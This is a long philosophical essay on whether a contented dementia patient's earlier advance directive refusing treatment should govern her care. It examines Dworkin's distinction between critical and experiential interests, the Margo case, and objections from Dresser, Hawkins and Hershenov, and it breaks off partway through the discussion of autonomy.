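# Critical and Experiential Interests: Should a Contented Dementia Patient's Past Wishes Govern Her Care?

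## The case of Margo and the two kinds of interest

An advance directive is an instruction a competent person gives about her care in case she loses the capacity to decide for herself. People often write one with dementia in mind. Dementia is a lasting decline in memory, reasoning and other mental abilities, and Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. *Losing persons* (Milford, 2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that more than 55 million people have dementia.

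Some of these directives refuse treatment that would prolong life. A person who signed one may later develop dementia and be content, having forgotten the directive or stopped caring about the reasons behind it. If she then catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure, her doctors and family have to choose between following the directive and prolonging a life she now seems glad to have.

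Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford and New York University, introduced most of the terms used in the debate about this choice, first in a 1986 essay and then in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). He argued that the earlier wish should prevail because following it respects the patient's autonomy and, more surprisingly, is also best for her. Critics have since disputed nearly every step of his reasoning, and most of them focus on the same patient, a woman named Margo.

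### What Firlik saw and what Dworkin added

Andrew Firlik, later a neurosurgeon, met Margo while he was a medical student taking an elective in gerontology, and published an account of her in 1991. She was 55 and had Alzheimer's disease. Every day she painted the same picture, circles within circles. She was reading a mystery novel, but she seemed to pick its pages at random. She liked peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and the company of familiar people whose names she did not know. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known". According to Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, this ran against his first intuitions about such a life. In the passage that Milford quotes, Firlik asks how Margo keeps a sense of who she is, and what remains of a person who can store no new memories while the old ones fade.

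Dworkin invented the directive. He asked readers to suppose that Margo, years earlier and fully competent, had signed a formal document, and he varied its terms. In one version she leaves all her property to charity, so that nobody can spend it on her care. In another she refuses treatment for any other serious, life-threatening disease she might contract. In the most extreme version she asks that someone kill her "as soon and as painlessly as possible". Five years before Firlik's account was published, Dworkin (1986) had already asked in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* whether a competent person may rule out life-prolonging treatment for his later self even if that later self pleads for it. He had largely worked out the argument before he applied it to Margo.

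Later retellings tend to treat the invented directive as part of the real Margo's life. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009), an article on Dworkin's book, presents the signing of the directive as an event in her past. This obscures how little anyone knows about the real Margo's earlier values. She may have prized independence and intellect, or she may have been an easygoing person who would have found her later life acceptable. Firlik's account is good evidence that a person with Alzheimer's disease can be happy, but it offers no evidence about how people who signed such directives fare once they have the disease.

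Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, fills the gaps with a wholly fictional patient, Rupina. When she refused treatment in advance, Rupina knew that Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly, that her refusal might shorten her life substantially, and that some patients are happy. She refused because she disliked the thought of her life ending with a phase of dementia, not to escape distress or a final vegetative stage. Now she is in the middle phase of the disease, content most of the time, and still cares about many things. She has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. Given these details, nobody can say that Rupina misunderstood the disease or meant only to refuse a miserable life.

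Hawkins cautions that Margo and Rupina are not typical, because many patients with Alzheimer's disease experience frequent fear and anxiety. Hawkins also points out that Dworkin said he would discuss only the end stage of the disease, but his examples look more like the middle stage. This matters because patients in the middle stage still have abilities that we can ignore when discussing only the end stage.

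### How surrogates usually decide

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision, and it varies from one decision to another. In Dworkin's example, a patient who cannot manage her business affairs may still understand the considerations relevant to whether she should stay at home or move to an institution. Dworkin contrasted this capacity with a more general competence, the ability to see single decisions in the context of a whole life organized around one's convictions. He thought that the right to autonomy depends on this general competence.

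When a patient lacks capacity for a decision, someone else, the surrogate, must make it. A directive can name the surrogate or tell the surrogate what to do. Its instructions can also request treatment, not just refuse it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Agnieszka Jaworska gives as one example a patient who calls herself a fighter and wants life-sustaining treatment no matter what.

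Jaworska describes a settled order of priority in law and medical ethics. If the patient left instructions, the surrogate follows them. If she left none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, working out from her past decisions and values what she would have decided if she still had capacity. The surrogate turns to best interests, asking what would be good for her, only when too little is known about her for substituted judgment or when she never had capacity. The rationale is that doctors must defer to a competent patient's refusal even when they think it bad for her, so respect for her autonomy already ranks above concern for her welfare. The same ranking should hold after she loses capacity if a surrogate can carry out her own decision or reconstruct it.

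Judges and lawyers first developed the upper two steps for patients who had lost consciousness, such as those in a persistent vegetative state. These patients have no experiences or present wishes that could conflict with what they used to want. A surrogate who follows a patient's old instruction may misunderstand it, but does not have to override anyone. Margo, however, is conscious, and her pleasures, habits and attachments seem to give her a stake in staying alive. A surrogate who followed her instruction would have to act against them.

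Substituted judgment also becomes unclear in her case. The surrogate must imagine what Margo would decide if she had capacity, but with her capacity restored she would presumably hold her old opinions again. The method then automatically gives the same answer as the directive, because the question leaves out the change in her that caused the problem. In *Death, Dignity, and Moral Status*, Hershenov criticizes a similar exercise, in which a doctor imagines the patient briefly becoming lucid and complaining that her wishes were ignored. He objects that the doctor is crediting the patient with interests she does not have.

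The best-interests standard also has problems. Surrogates have mainly used it when they knew little about the patient, so it has come to mean generic goods that any reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the concept doesn't require this. A person's best interests are whatever is best for her, and a surrogate could judge them in as much individual detail as the best theory of well-being allows. The surrogate therefore needs a view of what well-being is, and Dworkin tries to supply the relevant part of one by distinguishing two kinds of interest.

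### Experiential and critical interests

An experiential interest is an interest in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, gives the examples of eating when hungry and the warmth of a heater on a cold day. Dworkin's own examples include seeing *Casablanca* for the twelfth time, walking in the woods in October and sailing fast just off the wind. These things are good for a person because of how they feel and while they feel that way. If the twelfth viewing bores her, it does her no good of this kind. A person who prefers football to opera is not making a mistake. Dworkin thought that a life with none of these pleasures would be "preposterous".

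A critical interest is an interest in what a person judges to make her life good. Dworkin said his own included a close relationship with his children, some success in his work, and at least a minimal grasp of the advanced science of his era. Events can serve or harm such an interest without the person feeling anything. If a woman spends twenty years building up a village school, then moves abroad and never learns that it has closed, her experiences go on as before, but something she judged important to her life has failed.

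One activity can serve both kinds of interest. A father who cooks with his daughter on Sundays enjoys the cooking, and he also thinks that being close to her is part of living well. On a Sunday when she is sullen and the sauce burns, the cooking serves only his critical interest, since he does not enjoy it but would still not have skipped it. The two kinds of interest can also coincide completely. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* points out that a person could value the quality of her experiences and want her whole life to reflect that outlook. Such a person would have a critical interest in pleasure. If the real Margo had been like this, her earlier values would favor giving her the antibiotics, and there would be no conflict. Dworkin's distinction therefore does not imply that life with dementia is bad in general, because that depends on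 what the particular patient cared about.

As Franklin-Hall (2024) sets out in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, critical interests also differ from tastes in having an objective side. People want the objects of their critical interests because they believe those objects are valuable, and they can be wrong about that. A man who gave every weekend to his career may conclude at sixty that he was wrong to do so. He means that his life was worse for the time he missed with his children, even while he was satisfied with it, and not only that his preferences have changed.

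Critical interests also have a subjective side. Dworkin held what Franklin-Hall calls the endorsement thesis: nothing improves a person's life, in the critical sense, unless she endorses its value at some level. The thesis does not cover things that are useful to her only as means. Value, in Dworkin's phrase, "cannot be poured into a life from the outside". Suppose a woman's life would have been better if she had valued family more than achievement, but she appreciates only achievement to any real degree. Given her values, she will benefit from success at work but not from family life. Endorsement is necessary on this view but not sufficient, since getting something worthless does not benefit her even if she endorses it. Franklin-Hall suggests that Dworkin should have separated what would be good for a person if she endorsed it from what is good for her given what she actually endorses. A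 person deliberating about her own life thinks mostly about the former, while someone trying to help her has to consider the latter.

Because critical interests have an objective side, Margo's signature on a directive cannot by itself make it true that a life ending in contented dementia is worse for her. She may have been wrong out of ignorance, panic, or a contempt for dependence that she would have given up on reflection. Hawkins therefore takes Dworkin's argument to assume that her earlier judgment was reasonably informed and free of gross errors. That is a fair reading, but it means that a real directive would need some checking before being treated as a statement of its author's critical interests.

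The endorsement thesis, the idea that value in a life must come from the person living it, has wide appeal. It is harder to apply, because Dworkin's statement of it does not specify when in her life the person must give her endorsement. Margo once endorsed a life that ends before dementia takes hold, but she no longer does. Dworkin relied on the last view she held while she could still think about her life as a whole. A critic can instead apply the thesis to her present views and conclude that an early death cannot improve her life, since she sees no value in such a death now.

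### Three tests of the distinction

Much of Dworkin's language suits a person who has built her life around a theme. In *Life's Dominion* he wrote of a life seen as "an integral creative narrative". Carter doubts that many lives are like this. Severe illness, family tragedies and world events disrupt people's plans, and people also happily abandon them. At eighteen Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Years later, Carter realized the music was bad and gave up that belief without any sense of loss.

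Dworkin had an answer to this. In the 1986 essay he accepted that competent people often choose out of weakness, indecision or caprice, and mentioned people who are fanatical about their health but still smoke. He attributed to them a capacity to direct their lives in rough accordance with their values, a capacity he said some people largely waste. The definition of a critical interest also does not require a life plan. Someone who has drifted from job to job can still think it important to be a loyal friend. It would be odd to deny that she has a critical interest in loyalty merely because she has not organized the rest of her life around it.

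That reply preserves the distinction but makes it somewhat less useful in Margo's case. A refusal of treatment that grows out of decades of fierce independence is connected to much else that the person did and cared about. The same refusal is far less connected to the life of someone who filled in the form one afternoon and thought little more about it. If directives get their authority from critical interests, some will have much more authority than others.

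Another difficulty is that some goods a person appreciates in the moment amount to more than pleasure. Margo enjoyed the company of people she recognized, and this does not seem to be merely an experiential interest, like her enjoyment of sandwiches. If a drug gave her exactly the same feeling in an empty room, most people would think she had lost something, because with company she was responding to actual people who were being kind to her. Franklin-Hall asks more generally why appreciating a good at the time should not be enough, if the endorsement thesis is meant to ensure that the good is not alien to the person.

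Dworkin's best reply is probably the one Franklin-Hall considers on his behalf. Critical interests are supposed to make a life better, and perhaps only a lasting attitude can shape enough of a life to do that. Margo's pleasure in company would then not count as a critical interest. But Franklin-Hall concludes that people would still have more fleeting ways of benefiting from objective goods, and that these are not mere experiential interests. This makes Dworkin's task harder, because he must show that the earlier wish outweighs a kind of friendship, and perhaps some delight in color and shape, as well as pleasant sensations.

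Hershenov argues that critical and experiential interests are not the only kinds. He considers a patient whom Alzheimer's disease has reduced to the mental condition of an infant, and supposes that doctors discover a cure. Receiving it is surely in her interest. Yet she has no conscious wish for a cure, so Hershenov finds no experiential interest in one. He thinks her critical interests are gone, because they depended on brain structures that the disease has destroyed. If neither kind of interest explains why she should have the cure, there must be another kind. Hershenov proposes that every living thing has an interest in healthy development and functioning, whether or not it wants anything. For example, eating vegetables is in a child's interest even if the child doesn't want them.

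A referee offered Hershenov a counterexample involving two cures. One restores the patient's old capacities and interests, while the other restores normal functioning but leaves to chance what kind of life she will then prefer. Most people would choose the first for her, which suggests that her old interests still carry some weight. Hershenov answers that a young child's brain does not yet support such interests, and that an adult brain in a similar condition cannot support them either. He thinks people prefer the first cure because the patient probably did well with her old interests, so restoring them is safer. To show that this can fully explain the preference, he imagines an athlete's clone who suffers brain damage as a newborn and never develops any critical interests. If doctors could later rewire the clone's brain to make him either an athlete or a poet, they would be wise to choose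 the athlete because they know that a body like his can thrive that way, even though he has no past critical interests for them to consider.

The clone case shows that the safer bet can explain a preference of this kind, but not that it fully explains the preference in the patient's case. If the doctors knew that she would flourish equally after either cure, neither would be the safer bet, yet many people would still want to give her back the life she had chosen.

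Dworkin could make two further replies. He could say that Hershenov has assumed what he needed to prove. If a critical interest is a fact about what makes a person's life go well, given the judgments she made when she could make them, it need not vanish when she loses the brain structures that supported those judgments, and the patient has a critical interest in recovering. He could also point out that, as Hawkins describes experiential interests, a person has one in any experience she would appreciate if it occurred, and a cured patient would appreciate many. Neither reply fully covers a person who has been severely impaired since birth. She has no past judgments for a cure to honor, and the good of acquiring a full mental life seems greater than the pleasures that would come with it. Hershenov's argument is stronger in that case, and the two kinds of interest probably don't include everything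 that is good for people. Dworkin can accept this as long as what they leave out does not change the conclusion about Margo. Hershenov thinks it does, because he holds that living on is in the interest of people with dementia whether or not they want it.

### What Dworkin's argument needs

Even with the distinction in place, four further claims have to hold before Margo's imagined directive can defeat her present contentment.

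Dworkin's argument requires that Margo be the same person who signed the directive. He acknowledged in 1986 that many of his conclusions would fall if personal identity did not survive dementia. If Margo with dementia were a new person, the directive would be one person's attempt to control another's treatment, which would not be an exercise of autonomy. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar and one of his earliest critics, described a view of identity on which severe memory loss and psychological change may produce a new person, whose link to the earlier one could be no stronger than that between two strangers. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia.

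Dworkin's argument also requires that Margo be unable to form new critical interests. He thought that a patient like her has lost any sense of her life as a whole, and so has no current opinion about what would make it good. If he was wrong, she has a current judgment of the same kind as her earlier one, and she seems more like anyone else whose values have changed over time. Jaworska argues that many patients still hold values of their own. Confusing the stages of the disease seriously weakens the argument here, because Dworkin's claim is much more plausible for the end stage than for the middle stage, where his examples seem to belong.

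On Dworkin's view, Margo's old critical interests must outlast her ability to understand them. He relied on the idea that a person can benefit from something without feeling the benefit. The village school example gives that idea some support, but the school's founder still cares about it and merely hasn't heard the news, whereas Margo has stopped caring about what the directive was meant to protect. Hawkins adds that a patient like Rupina is aware of what is happening to her. If she falls seriously ill and her caretakers withhold treatment, she will notice and probably be frightened. Dworkin therefore needs to show that a person can benefit even from something she no longer wants and may well resist.

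Finally, the old interests must outweigh the experiential ones. Dworkin allowed that a patient's present attitudes, including her distress at the thought of death, have some weight, but he denied that they have enough. Everyday prudence seems to support him, since people regularly give up comfort for things they consider more important, as when a student spends the holidays on a dull subject to reach a long-term goal. The student, however, still has the goal and may enjoy reaching it. Margo would be giving up every pleasure she has left for a value she can no longer recall. Dworkin still gave that value priority because he thought it concerned her life as a whole, of which the years with dementia are only the last part.

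## The argument that following the past wish is good for the patient

Dworkin thought that following Margo's imagined directive would be good for her as well as respect her choice. Most people who would follow it would say that they were respecting her choice, even if the decision might be bad for her. On his view, a doctor who withholds the antibiotics would not have to weigh her autonomy against her welfare, because both would favor withholding them.

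In *The Sanctity of Human Life* (1994), a review of *Life's Dominion*, Rakowski found Dworkin's defense of a competent patient's right to decide when to die compelling. But Rakowski thought it "more doubtful" that doctors improve a permanently incompetent person's life by denying her essential care because she once asked them to.

### Dworkin's reasoning in steps

Dworkin did not set the argument out formally. Hawkins reconstructs it from *Life's Dominion*, and it comes to roughly this:

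1. A person's critical interests matter more to how well her life goes than her experiential interests do.
2. Her life goes well or badly as a whole, and the value of the whole is not just the sum of the value of its parts.
3. The last stage of a life affects the character of the whole.
4. An event can satisfy or defeat a critical interest without the person feeling it, even when she can no longer understand the interest.
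5. While competent, the patient made a reasonable and informed judgment that a life ending in dementia would be a worse life for her.
6. Letting her die of a treatable illness can therefore be best for her, although she is content and wants to live.

Dworkin thought that a life has a theme as well as a total of good and bad, and that it can hold together well or badly whatever the total. A contented year always raises the total, but it may not make the life better as a whole. In a passage that Hawkins quotes, Dworkin compares the last stage of an unconscious patient's life to "a play's last scene or a poem's last stanza", which affects how good the entire work is. The comparison can favor treatment as well as refusal. Dworkin imagined a surrogate who reasons that because a patient has fought against hopeless odds all her life, it is better for her to fight death to the very end, even while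 unconscious.

Dworkin had raised the same issue in 1986 without settling it. He asked whether a patient's best interests lie in making the rest of his life as pleasant as possible or in making his life as a whole better. He imagined a patient who wants care that would make him a serious burden to his family, and supposed that people lead better lives when they are not such burdens. It is then unclear whether letting this patient become "the burden he is now anxious to be" serves his interests.

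Dworkin's endorsement thesis requires the value at stake to come from the patient, not from other people's ideas about a dignified death. David Mitchell, in *The Importance of Being Important*, compares Margo's case with Dworkin's treatment of abortion, where ending one life may be the only way to prevent serious damage to another. On this comparison, both lives are Margo's, and her life may suffer least damage if others let her die.

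### Benefits that nobody feels

Margo has forgotten her directive, so Dworkin needs to show that something can benefit a person even after she has lost the ability to care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a sailor who wants his beautiful wooden boat to survive. After he dies, it still makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake. Experiential interests do not last in this way. If a woman loved playing with dolls as a child but would get nothing out of it now, giving her a doll does not benefit her.

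Death raises a further difficulty, because it removes the person it is supposed to benefit. The philosopher Kamm answers by comparing whole lives. If Schubert would have achieved even more in music had he not died so young, then his life was less good overall than the longer one would have been, and his death harmed him even though he was not there to suffer the harm. Likewise, if a longer life would have been worse overall, the earlier death was better for the person.

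Separating interests from experience can have strange implications. Mitchell notes that Dworkin thought events before a person's birth could be in or against her interests. Many philosophers also believe that most people are better off for having been born, and that in most possible courses of history any given person would never have existed. Together, these beliefs suggest that the actual world is close to the best possible one for the people who have lived in it. That is hard to believe, but it depends on the assumption that people can have interests in events before their birth, which Dworkin's argument about Margo does not require.

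The boat is a more useful test, but it is an easy case because the sailor died still loving the boat, and keeping it takes nothing from him. Suppose instead that he is alive and has dementia, no longer recognizes the boat, and would be happier in a nursing home with a garden, which his family can afford only by selling it. Many people who would keep the boat for his sake after his death would sell it in this case. They can agree that he still has some interest in the boat but think that interest matters less than his enjoyment of the garden. Margo has even more to lose, because following her past wish would mean her death.

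### How much can an ending cost?

Dworkin's conclusion depends on whether an ending out of keeping with the rest of a life lowers the value of the whole by more than the extra years add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman lives for seventy years at 8 points a year, followed by five contented years with dementia at 3 points a year. Her life totals 560 if she dies at seventy and 575 if she lives to seventy-five, so on a simple sum she is better off living. But if such an ending takes 30 points off the value of her life as a whole, the longer life falls to 545, and she would have done better to die at seventy.

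The shorter life is better if that penalty is more than 15 points, and the longer life is better if it is less. Someone can agree that lives have themes and that endings matter but still think the penalty is only 5 points, which would make the longer life better.

It also matters when the penalty falls. The doctors are not choosing for a healthy woman of seventy. By the time she catches pneumonia she already has dementia, and her life already includes the kind of ending she wanted to avoid. Say she has lived through two of the five years:

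| How the 30-point penalty falls | Total if she dies now | Total if she lives three more years |
|---|---|---|
| All of it when the dementia begins | 536 | 545 |
| 6 points for each year of dementia | 554 | 545 |

If the damage is already done, letting her die only deprives her of three contented years. Withholding treatment makes sense only if each further year harms the shape of her life by more than the 3 points of good it brings. Dworkin's comparison with a play doesn't clearly support the claim that each year does that much harm. A weak final scene may get worse as it drags on, but it usually does most of its damage in the first few minutes.

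The obvious basis for a large penalty is the patient's own judgment that the ending was bad enough to give up contented years to avoid it. In *The values of life*, den Hartogh (1997) objects that Dworkin fails to distinguish what has value for a person because she desires it or finds it pleasant from what objectively contributes to her well-being. This distinction makes the penalty hard to defend. If the penalty reflects how strongly she desired a different ending, someone has to explain why it stays the same size once the desire is gone. If it reflects an objective loss, the strength of her desire does not measure that loss. Dworkin's best option is probably to fall back on the endorsement thesis, on which a fitting end benefits only a person who endorses it. That explains why the penalty would apply to her and not to someone who never minded the prospect of dementia, but it does not show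 that the penalty is more than 15 points.

Another possible source of support is the common preference for lives that improve over lives that decline, which Byers discusses, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman. People tend to prefer a life in which hardship gives way to success over one in which early success gives way to hardship, even if the declining life contains more happy time. This is some evidence that the order of events matters, but it does not follow that cutting a declining life short improves it. A champion swimmer may regard everything after thirty as a decline, but few people would conclude that he should have died at thirty. Dworkin could answer that the swimmer can find new things to value, whereas he thought a patient like Margo cannot. But then the argument depends mostly on the claim that Margo has no critical interests except her old ones, and little on the preference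 for improvement.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jaworska argues that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story, while the patient's interest in surviving is more vital and is one she still actively has. This seems right for a short final phase after a long and full life. It is less obvious for someone who develops dementia at 50 and may spend a third of her life with it, but her contented years also add up to much more.

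### Does dementia spoil the earlier years?

A large penalty would be easier to defend if dementia damaged the seventy good years themselves, and some writers suggest that it does. Byers reports that Norman Cantor, a legal scholar who wants to avoid living with dementia, fears it would "soil" the image of the personality he has cultivated. Jeff McMahan, who reaches Dworkin's conclusion by a different route, called a period of dementia "an excrescence dangling at the end" of a life. David DeGrazia thinks a long phase of dementia can spoil a life if the person expected dementia to be degrading. Byers notes that Dworkin put the point less strongly.

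Byers replies that dementia deprives a person of a future she might have had but does not reduce the value of her past, such as a good marriage or useful work. Byers contrasts dementia with the case of a woman who discovers that her partner has always led a secret double life. Her discovery lowers the value of the years they shared, because those years were not what she took them to be. Developing dementia involves no such discovery about a person's earlier life.

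Byers is right that dementia leaves the 560 points intact, but Dworkin can accept this and say that the penalty applies to the life as a whole. A bad last chapter can make a novel worse without making the earlier chapters any worse. Part of Cantor's worry also remains. He cares about how people will remember him, and years of dementia may change their memories without changing anything he did. But Dworkin and his allies lose the most dramatic reason for a large penalty, that each further year with dementia diminishes something already achieved.

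Byers also questions the low value these writers give to the years with dementia. Velleman calls how well someone is doing at a given moment "an autonomous mode of value", meaning that it counts in its own right and not only for what it adds to a longer story. The 3 points a year in the example were an assumption. If Margo's years are worth 7 points each, which is not absurd for someone so happy, five of them add 35 and outweigh even a penalty of 30.

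### Dresser's objection about the present

Dresser had already objected, in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), to letting past wishes determine what is good for a patient now. A surrogate decides what will happen next and cannot improve the patient's earlier life. The decision can therefore serve only interests the patient can still have, which depend on her present capacities. A barely conscious patient has an interest in comfort and freedom from pain. One who can respond to people and things also has an interest in doing what she enjoys. If a patient can no longer value what her directive protected, following it does not benefit her now and may harm her.

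Dresser thought that courts often credited patients with interests they could not have. One of her examples is Mary Hier, a 92-year-old woman who had spent 57 years in hospital for psychiatric reasons. Hier pulled out her feeding tube, and in 1984 a Massachusetts appeals court refused to order surgery to replace it. The judges cited the operation's risk and doubtful benefit, but they also described her resistance as a plea for privacy and dignity. Dresser found no evidence in the court's opinion that Hier could still care about either. Hier may have wanted attention or disliked something in her surroundings. She later had the operation, after a trial court heard further medical testimony.

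Dresser proposed that surrogates decide according to the patient's "present best interests", based on careful observation of how she experiences her life. The most developed example is pain, which researchers had devised a way to judge from five behaviors (guarding, bracing, rubbing, grimacing and sighing). Dresser wanted similar work on patients' pleasures, distress and social life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers on Dworkin's behalf that a present decision can still satisfy some past interests, as when someone preserves the sailor's boat. It adds that because Margo is still the same individual, the critical interests she formed while autonomous remain her most important interests now, even though she can no longer take an interest in them.

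The boat example weakens the claim that nobody can do anything about a past interest, and Dresser partly concedes this. She draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought a living person could be harmed by what happens after her death. Feinberg wrote that someone whose hopes depend on something that will fail is already "betting a substantial component of his own good on a doomed cause", although nobody can know it yet. Dresser similarly allows that a competent person has an interest in controlling her later care, and that this interest can survive her loss of capacity. But Dresser regards it as an interest of the patient as she used to be. She gives it less weight than a competent patient's interest in deciding at the time, partly because someone writing in advance lacks up-to-date information and her interests may change drastically.

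The answer's other claim, that the old interests are still Margo's, is harder to assess. People do have interests in things they don't care about. A baby, for example, has an interest in being vaccinated because she will later enjoy being healthy. But Margo will never enjoy having avoided more years of dementia. Because she is the same individual, the old interests would be hers if they still existed, but this doesn't show that they do.

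### Hawkins's case for treating Rupina

Hawkins takes up this problem using a fictional patient, Rupina. Hawkins grants Dworkin that Rupina is the same person who wrote the directive, that she understood the disease when she wrote it, and that some benefits need not be felt, but still concludes that it is best for Rupina to get the antibiotics. Hawkins thinks it is a mistake to assume that a desire Rupina no longer has helps determine what is good for her. Many of Dworkin's critics make this assumption about the final stages of dementia, but Hawkins rejects it for every stage.

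Hawkins considers three ways of defending the assumption. The "autonomous agent" defense is that Rupina's old desire counts because she formed it as a competent adult, which is not true of any of her present desires. Hawkins replies that this confuses a person's authority to decide with what is good for her. People often pursue a goal they have thought about carefully, achieve it, and find that they are no better off by their own standards. Careful reflection makes a desire better evidence of what will be good for someone, but Rupina's enjoyment of her life and her desire for it to continue are strong evidence on the other side.

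The "self-conflict" defense treats the earlier and the present Rupina as parts of one life with separate interests. On this view, dying may be bad for the present part, but it would be good for the earlier part, whose interest is more important. Hawkins objects that if past parts of people had such claims, the claims would arise everywhere, not just in cases of dementia.

To show that they do not, Hawkins describes Fariya, who spends years writing poetry and wants above all to publish it. Later she decides to become a literary critic instead. Critics in her world believe that a good critic cannot also be an artist, and Fariya now thinks it lucky that nobody published her poems. If a friend arranges for a good publisher to bring them out, the friend harms her. Hawkins adds that we reach this verdict without considering the young poet's wishes at all.

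A defender of the self-conflict view might compare the earlier Rupina to a dead person, whose wishes we often respect. Hawkins tests this comparison by supposing that a charitable foundation gives you money to benefit either A or B. You have met neither, they are equally well off, and the money would do each the same amount of good, so there is no strong reason to prefer either. Now suppose that A is dead, but that you could benefit A just as much by using the money to fulfill A's wishes. Hawkins thinks it would be "preposterous" to regard the two claims as equal. Wills do not show otherwise, because they mostly extend a few rights the person had while alive, over her property, her body and the care of her dependents. If a dead person's interests count for so little against a living person's, the comparison cannot explain why the earlier Rupina should prevail. Pointing to her dementia doesn't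 help either, because we do not normally let people harm someone with dementia to benefit someone else.

This choice is hard to interpret. Readers may favor B because they don't believe that fulfilling a dead person's wishes could do A as much good, even though Hawkins stipulates that it would. But this would not help the self-conflict view, since it would mean that past interests are small to begin with. Hawkins also notes that if the parts of a life have separate interests, it is unclear what it would mean for anything to be good for Rupina herself, which was the original question.

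Dworkin's own defense, which Hawkins calls the "life-object" approach, avoids this problem because it concerns one woman and the shape of her life. Hawkins admits that Fariya's case does not refute it. Suppose Fariya develops a fast-growing brain tumor soon after changing careers. She will achieve little as a critic, and publishing the poems would give her life a better shape by the standards she held as a poet. Most people would still say that publishing them does her no good. Dworkin can agree, because Fariya autonomously gave up those standards, whereas Rupina gradually forgot hers without ever giving them up. Hawkins therefore needs a different argument.

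### Can something be good for a person who cannot welcome it?

Hawkins's argument rests on the "non-alienness principle". Something can be good in itself for a person at a certain time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. Her response may be a feeling or a favorable judgment. The principle states only a necessary condition, so a positive response is not enough to make something good for her.

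The principle applies only to what is good in itself, not to what is useful. Someone who thinks dancing is silly may be wise to take a class if she would come to love it, but the dancing itself becomes good for her only when she starts to appreciate it. The principle also allows for harms and benefits that people do not feel. Hawkins imagines Marvin, a tennis player at the height of his career who has an undiscovered tumor. The tumor can already be bad for him because he would be devastated to learn of it. Unlike Marvin, Rupina already knows what is happening to her, and no explanation will lead her to welcome it. Hawkins can therefore accept that benefits need not be felt and still deny that this death would benefit Rupina.

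Hawkins argues that supporters of many different theories of well-being accept the principle or something close to it. If well-being consists of pleasure, the principle follows. Those who think it consists of getting what one wants usually add that the wants must be well informed, partly because people sometimes get what they wanted and find it empty, as the tennis champion John McEnroe did at the top of his sport. Others think well-being consists of enjoying or loving worthwhile things, which also requires a response. Only those who think some things are good for people regardless of how they respond have to reject the principle. Dworkin can't easily take that view, since he insisted that value cannot come into a life from outside. He has to say that Rupina's earlier endorsement is enough, while Hawkins says she must be able to endorse the thing when it is supposed to benefit her.

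Dworkin could reply that the good of a well-shaped life doesn't belong to any particular time, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Hawkins finds such timeless goods very odd and sees no need for them, because we can usually say when someone benefits, even from a good that concerns her whole life. A woman who wants to devote herself to her family begins to benefit once she has done so to a degree she finds worthwhile, and later failures don't undo that benefit. Someone who wants an unbroken series of ever greater successes can't get what he wants until just before he dies. If Rupina's wish for a certain kind of ending is like his, it is fulfilled too late to benefit her, because by then she has stopped caring about it.

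I think this is the weakest part of Hawkins's case. Kamm compares Schubert's actual life with the longer one he might have had to judge which is better overall, and it isn't obvious that this judgment must identify a time when he is better or worse off. Hawkins treats death as a special case because the person is gone when it happens. A defender of Dworkin could extend the comparison to the shape of a life, but would then have to say that letting Rupina die benefits her, though not at any time in her life, even while she is asking to live.

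The defender could instead follow Feinberg and say that the benefit goes to Rupina at the time when she still had the desire. The non-alienness principle seems to allow this, because the younger Rupina would have been glad to know that her life would end as she wished. But this past benefit would have to be weighed against what Rupina now stands to lose, and Hawkins's choice between A and B suggests that the loss would usually matter more. By the same reasoning, publishing the poems would benefit the young Fariya, but few people think this gives anyone much reason to publish them.

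Hawkins still treats past desires as evidence of what might be good for a patient now. A former music teacher with dementia may have forgotten that she ever played the piano, and so never look for one. If someone sits her down at a piano and she finds playing deeply satisfying, then playing is good for her, and her caregivers may have thought of it only because they knew her history. If she finds it tedious, her old love of music gives them no reason to make her continue. Similarly, Rupina's past may help others guess what will please her, but it cannot make something good for her if she can no longer appreciate it. It also doesn't matter why she changed, because what is good for her would have changed just as much if she had deliberately reconsidered her values.

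These conclusions concern only what is good for Rupina. Hawkins takes no position on whether her doctors should treat her, and accepts that respect for her earlier decision might require them to follow the directive even though doing so is bad for her. If Hawkins is right, Dworkin fails to remove the conflict between Rupina's welfare and her earlier decision. Her welfare favors giving her the antibiotics, and anyone who would withhold them has to argue that her earlier decision binds her doctors even when following it is bad for her.

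## The argument that a competent past decision must be obeyed

Doctors already follow some decisions that are bad for the person who made them. American law generally lets a competent Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions, refuse one that would save his life. It also lets a patient refuse to have his legs amputated because he would rather die soon than live without them. These patients are exercising a right to autonomy, the right to make decisions about one's own life even when others judge them to be against one's interests. If Margo's imagined directive falls under the same right, her doctors may have to withhold the antibiotics even if Hawkins is correct that she would be better off with them.

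In his 1986 essay, Dworkin argued that the right to autonomy covers a past decision made while competent. He first asked why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the chooser, and then whether that reason still holds once she has dementia. He set aside cases in which stopping a patient from doing something foolish would agitate her so much that it would do more harm than good. Her caregivers should then let her go ahead for the sake of her welfare, whether or not she has any right to decide.

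### Two explanations of the right to decide

One popular explanation for respecting people's choices, which Dworkin called the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. On this view, a doctor who disagrees with a patient will sometimes be right but more often wrong, so people do better in the long run if nobody ever overrides their choices. *The problem of value change* (2024) attributes a related idea to the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who described self-determination as "instrumentally valuable in promoting a person's well-being".

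Dworkin objected that the right also protects choices that people don't believe are good for them. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke. A patient may turn down treatment she needs so that people who need it more can have it. Neither claims to know their own interests better than a doctor does, yet both are entitled to choose.

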